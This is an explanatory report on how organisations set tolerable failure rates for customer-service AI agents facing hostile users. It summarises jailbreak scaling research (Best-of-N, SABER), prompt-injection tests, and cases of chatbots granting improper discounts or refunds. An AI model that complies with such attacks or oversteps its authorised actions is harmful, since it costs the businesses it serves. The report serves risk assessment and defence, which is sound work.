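# Accepting the risk of AI agents when users and content may be hostile

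## How a tolerable failure rate is set, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Testing can't prove that an agent has no faults, so an organisation that wants to use one has to decide how much failure it will tolerate. It does this by setting an acceptance criterion, which is a condition, fixed in advance, under which it will regard the remaining risk as tolerable and let the agent go live. The condition is often a maximum failure rate, say one wrong action in 10,000 conversations, which the organisation checks by running many test conversations. This method comes from safety engineering, where failures are accidents. An agent that deals with the public also meets people who would gain from its failures, and two recent cases show the difference.

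In 2026 Quinn, a chatbot used by the dealership BMW Toronto, offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his 2021 BMW X3 and booked an appointment to complete the deal. The customer used no tricks; he faced a large repair bill and wanted to sell (The Drive, *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3*). The dealership soon phoned to revoke the offer, which it said should have been $20,000 (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). The chatbot had offered exactly what the customer still owed on his car loan. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price, and that an employee later spotted the error (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026, *It's okay to stub your toe*). The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

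The other case rests on the account of one anonymous shop owner in the United Kingdom, who posted it on Reddit, and the press repeated it without verifying it. He said a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to grant a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order of more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* quotes him as saying that he expected to lose thousands on materials alone and had been threatened with small-claims proceedings if he did not honour the order. According to his account in the Russian outlet Championat, the chatbot's job was to answer questions, it had worked well for more than six months, and the shop had never set up any discount for it to give. The customer talked to it for about an hour, and the owner cancelled the order by hand.

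The failure at BMW Toronto was accidental. The customer wrote what a seller would write, and a fault in the handling of two sums of money caused the failure. Another customer with a car loan might have triggered it the next day, or nobody might have for a year. The British customer, if the account is true, searched for a weakness. He tried one approach after another, kept what worked and pressed on from 25% to 80%. The six good months before him were real evidence about the chatbot, but only about how it handled customers who were not trying to make it fail. The owner could still cancel, whereas an agent with access to a payment tool might have sent the money before anyone looked.

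### Where the chance in a failure rate comes from

It is misleading to treat a failure rate as a property of software in the way that a melting point is a property of a metal. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how far anyone can demonstrate that a program is very reliable. Mechanical parts wear out or break under excessive load, and engineers can to some degree choose their reliability during design. Software fails when a specific and non-obvious combination of events triggers a design fault, and a program does not gradually approach failure as some general stress increases. Two inputs that look almost alike can produce a right answer and a disastrous one.

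A conventional program that starts from the same state and receives the same input does the same thing each time. If it miscalculates the refund on an order with two vouchers, it miscalculates it on every such order. The chance in its failure rate therefore comes largely from outside, from which inputs happen to arrive. Two terms are useful here. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in ordinary use: so many late parcels, so many wrong sizes, a few orders with two vouchers. A failing input is an input, or a family of similar inputs, on which the agent does what it must not do. Write q(x) for the share of ordinary traffic that consists of input x, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails when x arrives. The failure rate p is then a sum over all inputs:

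p = Σ q(x) · f(x)

For the conventional program, f(x) is either 0 or 1. Language models add a second source of chance because they usually generate text through a series of weighted random draws, so the same message can get different responses. If a message gets a correct refusal 19 times out of 20 and an improper refund the other time, f(x) is 0.05. The same sum still gives p, which still depends heavily on the operational profile. An agent can have a very low p even if f(x) is high for some inputs, as long as those inputs are rare.

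A failure rate is therefore a property of a system and its users together. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. In 1993, they saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to describe the demands of an environment well enough to relate the two.

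### Setting the limit: the example of a refund agent

In safety engineering, a computer's tolerable failure rate comes from the larger system it is part of. The best-known requirement that Littlewood and Strigini discuss is the one for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it looks, because over a fleet of 1,000 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years it leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and the system in question is one of many on board.

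The unit for the failure rate also depends on how the system operates. Failures per hour suit a system that controls a process continuously. An emergency shut-down system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the better measure is its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when it is needed. For an agent that serves customers, it is natural to count each conversation as one demand.

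In this invented example, a retailer's refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. An improper refund is one that the retailer's policy does not allow, and the average one costs £40. The retailer sets its limit at one improper refund in 10,000 conversations. At exactly that rate, it would expect ten a month, costing £400, or £4,800 a year. The monthly number would vary by chance, but if the failures are independent, it would be 15 or fewer in about 95 months out of 100, so even a bad month would cost around £600. Most retailers would readily accept this.

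In this calculation, the decision is easy because the loss per failure is small and the number of failures stays close to its average. Both depend on who is talking to the agent as well as on the agent itself.

### The zero-failure test

The retailer still has to show that the agent meets the limit. Suppose that it runs n test conversations, each drawn independently from the operational profile, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, one conversation passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability

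(1 − p)^n

A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The refund agent's limit is 1/10,000, so the retailer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. It simulates 30,000 conversations, finds no improper refund, and approves the agent.

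Under this rule, a single failure among the 30,000 conversations would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. With one failure, the retailer would have needed about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. Even a test with no failures doesn't mean that the first month will have none. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results, because it gives the probability of the event of interest. With a prior that treats all failure rates alike, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again without failure. For the refund agent, their formula gives a chance of 30,000/(30,000 + 100,000), or about 23%, that the first month passes without an improper refund. This is consistent with the limit, which allows ten improper refunds in that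 month.

They concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, and a retailer may have grounds for more optimism, such as good experience with an earlier version. But an optimistic prior cannot make up for a short test. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, an observer must have believed before the test that it had nearly an even chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds almost nothing.

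The bound shrinks only in proportion to n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many conversations. A limit of one in a million would take three million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper on safety-critical software, notes that IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the UK nuclear industry never allowed an assumed probability of failure on demand better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever its developers believed. Anyone who needed higher reliability had to get it from separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The refund agent's limit happens to be 1 in 10,000 too, which is ample for a retailer with £40 at stake, and simulated conversations are cheap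 enough to demonstrate it.

If the agent fails in conversation 12,000 and the developers rewrite its instructions, a cautious retailer restarts the count of conversations from zero, because the repaired agent is a new system and the repair may have introduced a fault of its own. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time and see no failure arise from the fix.

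Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of execution time between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so nearly twelve times the testing brought less than four times the reliability. This is probably because the faults that show up often also show up early and developers remove them, leaving faults that ordinary use rarely triggers. In data the same paper cites on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution, too rarely for users to complain about them or for any sensible test budget to find them.

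### What the test assumes

To infer a bill of at most £400 a month from 30,000 test conversations without a failure, we have to assume that the test inputs resemble future inputs, that the trials are independent, and that nobody chooses inputs because they cause failures.

Testers rightly worry most about the assumption that test cases resemble real use. Simulated customers may be more polite than real ones, write better English, or never mention a car loan. If a test suite for the Toronto chatbot had contained no sellers with outstanding loans, no amount of testing would have revealed the confusion over the payout (whether the dealership ran such tests is not known). Traffic also changes over time. When a Christmas season or a new product line alters the operational profile, the old bound no longer quite applies. These are ordinary engineering problems, and testers can address them by sampling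 real conversation logs, comparing them with the test set, and repeating the test when the traffic changes. This has sometimes been done well in industry, and the predictions from testing later held up in operation.

The assumption that trials are independent is easier to overlook. If the retailer produced its 30,000 conversations by varying names and order numbers in 300 scripts, and the agent's behaviour depends only on the script, the retailer has run only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 3/300, or one in 100, and the agent could be making up to 1,000 improper refunds a month instead of ten. Real test sets will mostly fall between this case and full independence, so a large number of conversations is weak evidence unless one knows how varied they are.

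When there is an adversary, we can no longer assume that nobody chooses inputs because they make the agent fail. In the formula above, the test measures f(x) with the weights q(x) of ordinary traffic. A customer who wants money from the agent shifts the weight to inputs where f(x) is high. Suppose that one kind of message makes the agent pay out every time, and that one honest customer in 50,000 sends it. The agent's failure rate is then one in 50,000, which is well inside the limit, and it has a better than even chance of passing the test without a failure. But it fails every time for a customer who knows about the message and sends it. A customer who doesn't know about the message can search for it, and his chance of finding it grows with the number of attempts. Even the fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years may be useful to him, since it is rare because people seldom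 send the input that triggers it, not because that input is hard to send.

Hostile conversations are part of the retailer's traffic, so a test set without them is incomplete. But adding them to the operational profile in their proper proportion is not enough, because neither their proportion nor their content is stable enough to estimate from a sample. Seasonal drift does not depend on where the agent is weak, but what an adversary sends tomorrow depends on what the agent did today, and how many adversaries turn up depends on whether the last one got paid. A test that uses last month's hostile messages therefore measures only how the agent handles those messages.

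The 3/n bound is still reasonable for honest customers, who probably account for most of the 100,000 conversations, and the retailer needs to know it. But the £400 is not a forecast of total losses. Organisations that follow security standards such as ISO/IEC 27005 also set acceptance criteria, but in doing so they consider what somebody might do on purpose as well.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

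Computer security has had a name for this distinction since the 1990s. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, but researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication because an opponent can alter the messages at will. In effect, the designer has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper calls this Satan's computer and contrasts it with the more common task of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier's foreword to *Security Engineering*, Anderson's later textbook, explains that Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors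 and mistakes, while Satan's has to work despite an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

A long record of apparent soundness can be worth little against such an opponent. Denning and Sacco proposed a protocol with three messages in 1982, and it was not until 1994 that another researcher, Abadi, noticed that the recipient of the last message could use it to impersonate the sender to somebody else.

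Anderson and Needham describe a bank fraud that is closer to the case of the refund agent. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could put another person's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the method to others. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials and to bad publicity that forced the bank to move to fully online processing.

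Honest customers do not re-encode their cards, so the failing input had a share of zero in the bank's operational profile and contributed nothing to the failure rate. The bank could have tested 30,000 or 30 million ordinary withdrawals, and all would have passed.

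## How searching and repeating turn a rare failure into a common one

The criminal with the card-encoding machine first had to find the flaw, and then he could use it again and teach it to others. Fairly simple arithmetic describes both the search and the repetition, and shows that neither depends much on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Blind retrying

The weakest attacker has no idea where an agent's faults lie. He sends the kind of request that any customer might send, over and over, and waits for one to go wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. His chance of at least one success is therefore

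1 − (1 − p)^k

If the retailer's refund agent is at its limit of one improper refund in 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one improper refund is 9.5% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. The zero-failure test uses the same formula, so an attacker who retries blindly is in effect repeating the retailer's test, except that he hopes for a failure and stops when he gets one.

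Blind retrying is a poor way to steal refunds. If each refund is £40 and one conversation in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker earns an average of 0.4 pence per conversation, which would barely cover the electricity. Blind retrying becomes a serious threat when the attacker needs only one success, for instance if the agent can send out a file of customer records.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Because a language model's replies are partly random, even resending the same message can count as a new attempt. In the earlier example, a message got a correct refusal 19 times out of 20. A customer who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one improper refund. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a very small test of repetition. A prompt written to make a group of cooperating agents reveal sensitive information failed in all five trials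 when the testers sent it once, but succeeded in three out of five when they repeated it up to 15 times.

How close real attempts come to independence has to be measured. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to summarise texts containing a planted instruction to call a tool. Repeated attempts were close to independent. When the attacker kept sending the same prompt, the results clustered somewhat, but the estimated chance of success after ten attempts fell only to 93.6%. A larger commercial model could behave differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the input at random or because the system responds at random. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the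 number of attempts. Defenders have the same problem when their tests repeat, as with a retailer whose 30,000 test conversations came from 300 scripts.

### When some scenarios are harder than others

So far p has been a single number, but it can vary with the attacker's goal. An attacker might want a refund on an item he never returned or another customer's address, and an agent may resist one of these attacks much better than the other. Testers call each goal, with its setting, a scenario. They usually report the attack success rate after k attempts, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

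Suppose that 9% of single attempts to attack an agent succeed, averaged over a set of scenarios. If every scenario has a success rate of 9%, at least one attack will succeed in almost all of them within 100 attempts each. If instead the agent always fails in 9 scenarios out of 100 and never fails in the other 91, attacks will still have succeeded in only 9% of scenarios after a million attempts each. A test with one attempt per scenario cannot distinguish between these two cases.

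Most of the evidence on this comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that tries random variations of a refused request, such as odd capital letters, until the model complies. The paper found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. The attacked models also identified no difference between successful and unsuccessful variants when given lists of both, so a defender would struggle to filter out the dangerous ones.

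The average success rate in those experiments rose with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. For any single request, the chance of continued refusal shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. But a small fraction of requests have such low success rates that the average follows a power law, meaning that it changes in proportion to k raised to a fixed power. The attack's success rate on one model, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law, because the attack could succeed on every test request within the permitted number of attempts and so no extremely resistant requests slowed the average.

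Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction, which they call SABER. They treat the success rate θ of each scenario as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α+β), and a small α means that many scenarios have success rates close to zero. In a scenario with rate θ, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of scenarios that still hold after N attempts:

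[Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) approaches N^(−α), so

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, the mean success rate for one attempt is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. For 100 attempts, 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, and 1.69 times 0.158 is 0.27, so the attack fails in about 27% of scenarios and succeeds in about 73%. For 1,000 attempts, the success rate is about 89%. The approximation is rough for small N, so the value for ten attempts below comes from the exact expression.

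| Attempts per scenario | All scenarios equally hard (9%) | Difficulty varies (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | about 73% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | about 89% |

With these parameters, about 30% of scenarios have an attack success rate below 1 in 100, and about 12% have a rate below 1 in 1,000. These low-rate scenarios account for most of the difference between the columns. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of scenarios where no attack has succeeded to about 40% of its previous value, and it takes about 6,600 attempts per scenario for attacks to succeed in 95% of scenarios.

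The slower curve describes an attacker who insists on one particular goal, so it may reassure the retailer more than it should. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a scenario at random for each attempt and counts any success. The simple formula then applies again, using the mean success rate. With a mean of 9%, this attacker has a 61% chance of success within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 50. If he can recognise the weak scenarios, he will do better still, because in about 8% of scenarios more than three attempts in ten succeed.

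### How well small tests predict large numbers of attempts

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They ran the requests through all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges of success. For each request in each combination, they collected 10,000 responses to establish the true success rate after 1,000 attempts. They then used SABER to predict that rate from only 100 attempts per request.

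SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and results table, though its introduction gives 1.25. The usual shortcut, which puts each request's success rate over the 100 attempts into the simple formula, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. By the rule of three, that request's true success rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. In the combination where SABER did worst, it predicted 82.5% and the shortcut predicted 67.0%, against a true rate of 88.6%. SABER also tends to underestimate, which is the dangerous kind of error for anyone deciding whether to accept a risk.

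The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini used a trained model to append misleading text to a request, and another changed letters at random. The fitted parameters imply that the appended text succeeded on roughly 27% of first attempts and the random changes on roughly 15%. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the appended text, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the appended text. The appended text works well on some requests and hardly at all on others, whereas the random changes have at least a small chance on nearly all of them. A retailer that tried each attack once and defended against the more successful one would have chosen the appended text, although the random changes succeed on more requests when an attacker can keep trying.

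The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Random letter changes against Llama-3.1-8B took 484 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests, and SABER predicted 466 from 200 attempts. A business can interpret this number more easily than a percentage, because it can compare 484 attempts with the number of conversations it allows a customer in a day. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts on each of 1,000 scenarios gave the steadiest estimate of α, so it is better to spread attempts across many scenarios than to concentrate them on a few.

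The Beta distribution is a less certain choice of curve. It passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations, but it implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in every scenario, which may not be true. If a share π of scenarios is unbreakable, for example because a filter outside the model blocks the outcome, the success rate levels off at 1 − π however long the attacker persists. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case.

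Two other papers dispute the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that carefully constructed attack text can turn the slow power law into exponential growth on weaker models, if it lifts even the hardest scenario above some minimum success rate. On one small model that minimum was about 10%, a rate at which all 44 of 44 attempts would fail in fewer than one scenario in 100. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) replies that such a switch could be an artefact of limited test sets. It assumes that success rates follow a log-normal distribution, which makes the exponent grow slowly with the number of attempts. Biroli fitted this distribution using 100 variants per request and extrapolated to 10,000, on five open language models with three to nine billion parameters. If this is right, a power law fitted to a small test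 will underestimate how often very long attacks succeed, which would fit SABER's tendency to underestimate. When deciding whether to accept the risk, it is safer to treat extrapolations far beyond the tested number of attempts as a lower estimate.

### Forecasting a failure that has not happened yet

SABER starts from a test that produced some successes, but the retailer's test produced none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address that situation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that a pass or a fail is only one random sample and hides how close the model came to failing. They therefore measure the probability that a given query produces the unwanted output, either by sampling many responses to it or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Then they look at how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

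They found that the negative logarithm of the largest probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 test conversations has a one in 9 million chance of producing an improper refund, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 3,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms are about 16 and 8, so the value halves when the number of conversations grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 4 for 10,000 conversations and 2 for 100,000. The most dangerous of a month's 100,000 conversations would then produce an improper refund about one time in seven, even though the test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly have passed without a failure.

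To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is coarse, since a forecast loss of £400 might turn out to be £40 or £4,000, but the retailer still learns more from it than from a list of passed tests. When forecasting the risk from the single most dangerous query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten most dangerous. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

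The forecasts hold only if future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues tested what they call non-adaptive adversaries, who do not change their queries in response to the model. They say that real adversaries may adapt, which they did not study.

SABER has the same gap. Its attempts are independent draws from a fixed procedure, so the thousandth is no more likely to succeed than the first. Biroli also excludes attacks that revise themselves. But the British customer who moved from 25% to 80% was learning from each reply. Someone who learns this way becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so a curve fitted to independent attempts is a poor guide to his eventual success. In *IterInject* (2026), 616 of 635 successful attacks on agents came only after the attacking program had revised its text using feedback. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), training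 the attacker reduced the average number of attempts before a first success from 52.3 to 1.3.

### Using the same failing input again

An attacker who has found a failing input can reuse it without searching again. Suppose the refund agent fails on an input that honest customers produce once in a million conversations. A test of 30,000 conversations has a 97% chance of missing that input ((1 − 1/1,000,000)^30,000), so the agent will very probably pass.

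If nobody looks for this input, it hardly matters. At 100,000 conversations a month, honest customers will enter it by chance about 1.2 times a year. If the agent pays out £40 in 60% of those cases, the cost is about £29 a year.

Now suppose that one attacker finds this input. It works for him 60% of the time too, because it triggers the same fault. He chooses above-average orders worth £150 and uses the input 300 times before anyone at the retailer notices. That gives him 180 refunds and costs the retailer £27,000, more than five times the £4,800 it was prepared to lose in a year, even though the fault barely affects the measured failure rate. Failed attempts are only a nuisance to him, and if he can try again on the same order, at least one of two attempts will succeed 84% of the time.

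The general formula follows from the same steps. Let A be the number of people who attack the agent in a year and F the chance that any one of them finds a failing input, so that on average A · F of them do. Each one who finds it uses it R times before the retailer detects and stops him. A share w of those uses succeeds, and each success costs v. The expected loss from attacks is then

L = A · F · R · w · v

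In the example, A · F is 1, R is 300, w is 0.6 and v is £150.

The ordinary failure rate p does not appear in this formula, and it does not determine F, even though an agent that fails more often might seem easier to break. That rate is the average of f(x), the agent's chance of failing on input x, weighted by each input's share of ordinary traffic. An attacker has his own distribution of inputs, a(x), so each of his attempts succeeds with probability Σ a(x) · f(x). This equals p only if he sends the same mix of inputs as honest customers, which is the blind retrying this calculation began with.

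These losses also vary widely from year to year around the £27,000 average. If 20 people attack the agent in a year and each has a 5% chance of finding the input, A · F is again 1. In about 36% of years nobody finds it and the loss is zero, while in some years two or three people do. The retailer could therefore learn little about its exposure from a quiet first year. Accidental refunds, by contrast, were predictable because many small, unrelated events made up the total.

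The factors also aren't independent of one another. A larger v attracts more attackers. People who find a working input may sell it or post it online, and after that F is close to 1 for everyone who has read about it. An input may also come from an attack on a different agent. In its small sample, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* found that prompts which worked well on one agent were also likely to work on others. The retailer has the clearest control over R. If it had noticed the pattern after ten uses, the loss would have been £900.

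### What a reported success rate counts

The retailer can set v from its price list and R from its monitoring, but it relies largely on attack tests for F. The success rate from such a test depends on what the testers counted. Suppose they make ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and 20 scenarios produce exactly one success each. They could correctly report that 2% of attempts succeeded or that 20% of scenarios had a successful attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

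In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. They ran eight attacks against three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first was a phrase search that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed written scoring instructions. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search and 2.7% by the language model. Much of the gap came from responses that only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses did this.

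Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. For a different attack, built on fictional stories, the success rate was zero according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Halder and colleagues likewise found that judging attacks by searching for refusal phrases overstates their success.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. In the original set-up of Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests beat the story-based attack on one model by 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story-based attack only one. When both were allowed up to five, the story-based attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer separate starting points, so the number of responses cannot explain the whole reversal.

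They also sent each of the 50 requests 100 times to one model, Llama 2-7B, without any attack. Depending on the judge, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, and an informal reading by hand suggested about 42%. Some of these successes are real, because a model that refuses once may comply later. Others are the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over attempts just as the agent's do. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success within 50 attempts for 39.5% of requests. The study is small, nobody had validated its language-model judge for this task, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. But the differences are large enough that the counting rules matter when reading any other report.

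Part of this is easier for agents that act through tools, because records show whether a refund left the account and no judge has to interpret the wording of a reply. The retailer still has to say what counts as one attempt (a message, a conversation or a new customer account), how many attempts it allowed in each scenario, and whether testers could change their approach after a failure. Without those details, a 2% attack success rate could mean that the agent is robust or that the test stopped after one try.

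### Why a lower failure rate does not solve the problem

The retailer could protect itself against blind retrying by setting a stricter limit. If it required a failure rate of one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, even 10,000 attempts would have only a one in 100,000 chance of success. A stricter limit could also help somewhat against other attacks, because better training may well make an agent more reliable on both ordinary and hostile inputs.

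It fails as an acceptance criterion, partly because nobody could check it. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one in a billion takes three billion conversations without a failure, or 2,500 years of the retailer's traffic. More importantly, p can fall without affecting an attacker, because the fastest way for developers to lower it is to fix the faults that customers hit most often. If they reduce accidental refunds from 120 a year to 12, the expected cost of accidents drops from £4,800 to £480. But if the input that honest customers produce once in a million conversations still causes a failure, the attacker can still take his £27,000.

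A low failure rate would protect the retailer if it held for each input, including those no honest customer would write. If no message could make the agent pay out more than once in 10,000 times, even the cleverest attacker could only keep retrying, and at £150 a refund he would earn at most 1.5 pence per attempt on average. But this protection depends on the largest value of f(x), and a test that samples ordinary conversations measures only the average. To support a claim about the largest value, the retailer needs either evidence from people who have seriously tried to make f(x) large, or a limit outside the model that blocks the payment whatever the model writes.

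## Customers who probe an agent for gain

An agent's customers are well placed to find inputs that make it fail. A customer who wants an improper refund needs only the shop's chat window, which he has a right to use, whereas the criminal who defrauded the cash machines needed a card-encoding machine. The customer sees every reply, so he learns from each refusal, and when a conversation goes badly he can often close it and start again. If he succeeds, he gains money, goods or free service, and he may tell others what worked.

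These advantages raise several factors in the formula for expected losses from attacks. Open access and the prospect of gain attract more attackers. Feedback and the chance to start over help each attacker find an input that makes the agent fail, and new conversations let the attacker reuse it.

Shops had dishonest customers before they had chatbots. Some people wear a dress once and then return it, or report a parcel missing after receiving it. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations comes from somebody willing to lie for a refund, that is 100 conversations a month, ten times the number of accidental improper refunds the retailer was prepared to accept.

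### From haggling to fraud

Many customers who push an agent are doing nothing wrong. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, one visitor tried without success to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out the shop's margins (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). Another customer offered to make a video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt, according to RetailWire, while a reporter who tried the same approach for a candle got nothing. Whether the free sweatshirt was a failure depends on how much the shop wanted the publicity.

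A customer can also apply pressure without lying. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models deal with upset people, includes a customer who demands a full refund 35 days after his purchase, although the policy allows 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. A model that repeated the policy at every turn made him angrier. After training for such conversations, the model asked what was really wrong and offered a fix that the policy allowed, which he accepted. More serious attempts involve deception, from falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, to forging a document to prove it, to posing as somebody else to get into their account.

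An agent often cannot tell whether a customer is honest, because an honest person and a liar may type the same words. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer-service agents on six kinds of misuse, including disclosing personal data and destroying records in bulk. When the testers stated a malicious goal openly, the agents sometimes complied with requests for financial fraud but never complied in the other five categories. According to the paper, this is because an agent uses the same refund tool for proper and improper refunds, and can distinguish them only by checking the details against the policy.

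An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify where on the scale a failure begins. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the refund agent gives 40 goodwill vouchers to people who complained loudly, ten refunds without the proof of damage the policy requires, and two refunds based on forged documents. The failure rate is 5.2%, 1.2% or 0.2%, depending on where the retailer sets the threshold. The threshold is easier to apply if it refers to what the agent did, since nobody can reliably infer a customer's intentions from a transcript.

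If a retailer's policy is to refund missing parcels worth less than £20 without proof, an agent that pays a liar has followed the policy, and a human clerk would have paid him too. The retailer should know how much such claims cost, but the cost comes from the policy, and a better agent would not reduce it.

### Tests with dishonest simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents with simulated customers. In τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail tasks, one language model plays the customer while the agent being tested looks up orders and changes bookings under a written policy. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" in such tests, in which models playing customers tend to be more cooperative than real people.

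Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, measured how much results change when the customer is less cooperative. They selected 20 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In each, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They identified the forbidden actions by running an agent without any policy on each task and inspecting by hand everything it did beyond the permitted actions. An attack counted as successful only if the tested agent carried out a forbidden action. This is stricter than counting task failures, because an agent that bungles a cancellation fails its task but gives the customer nothing.

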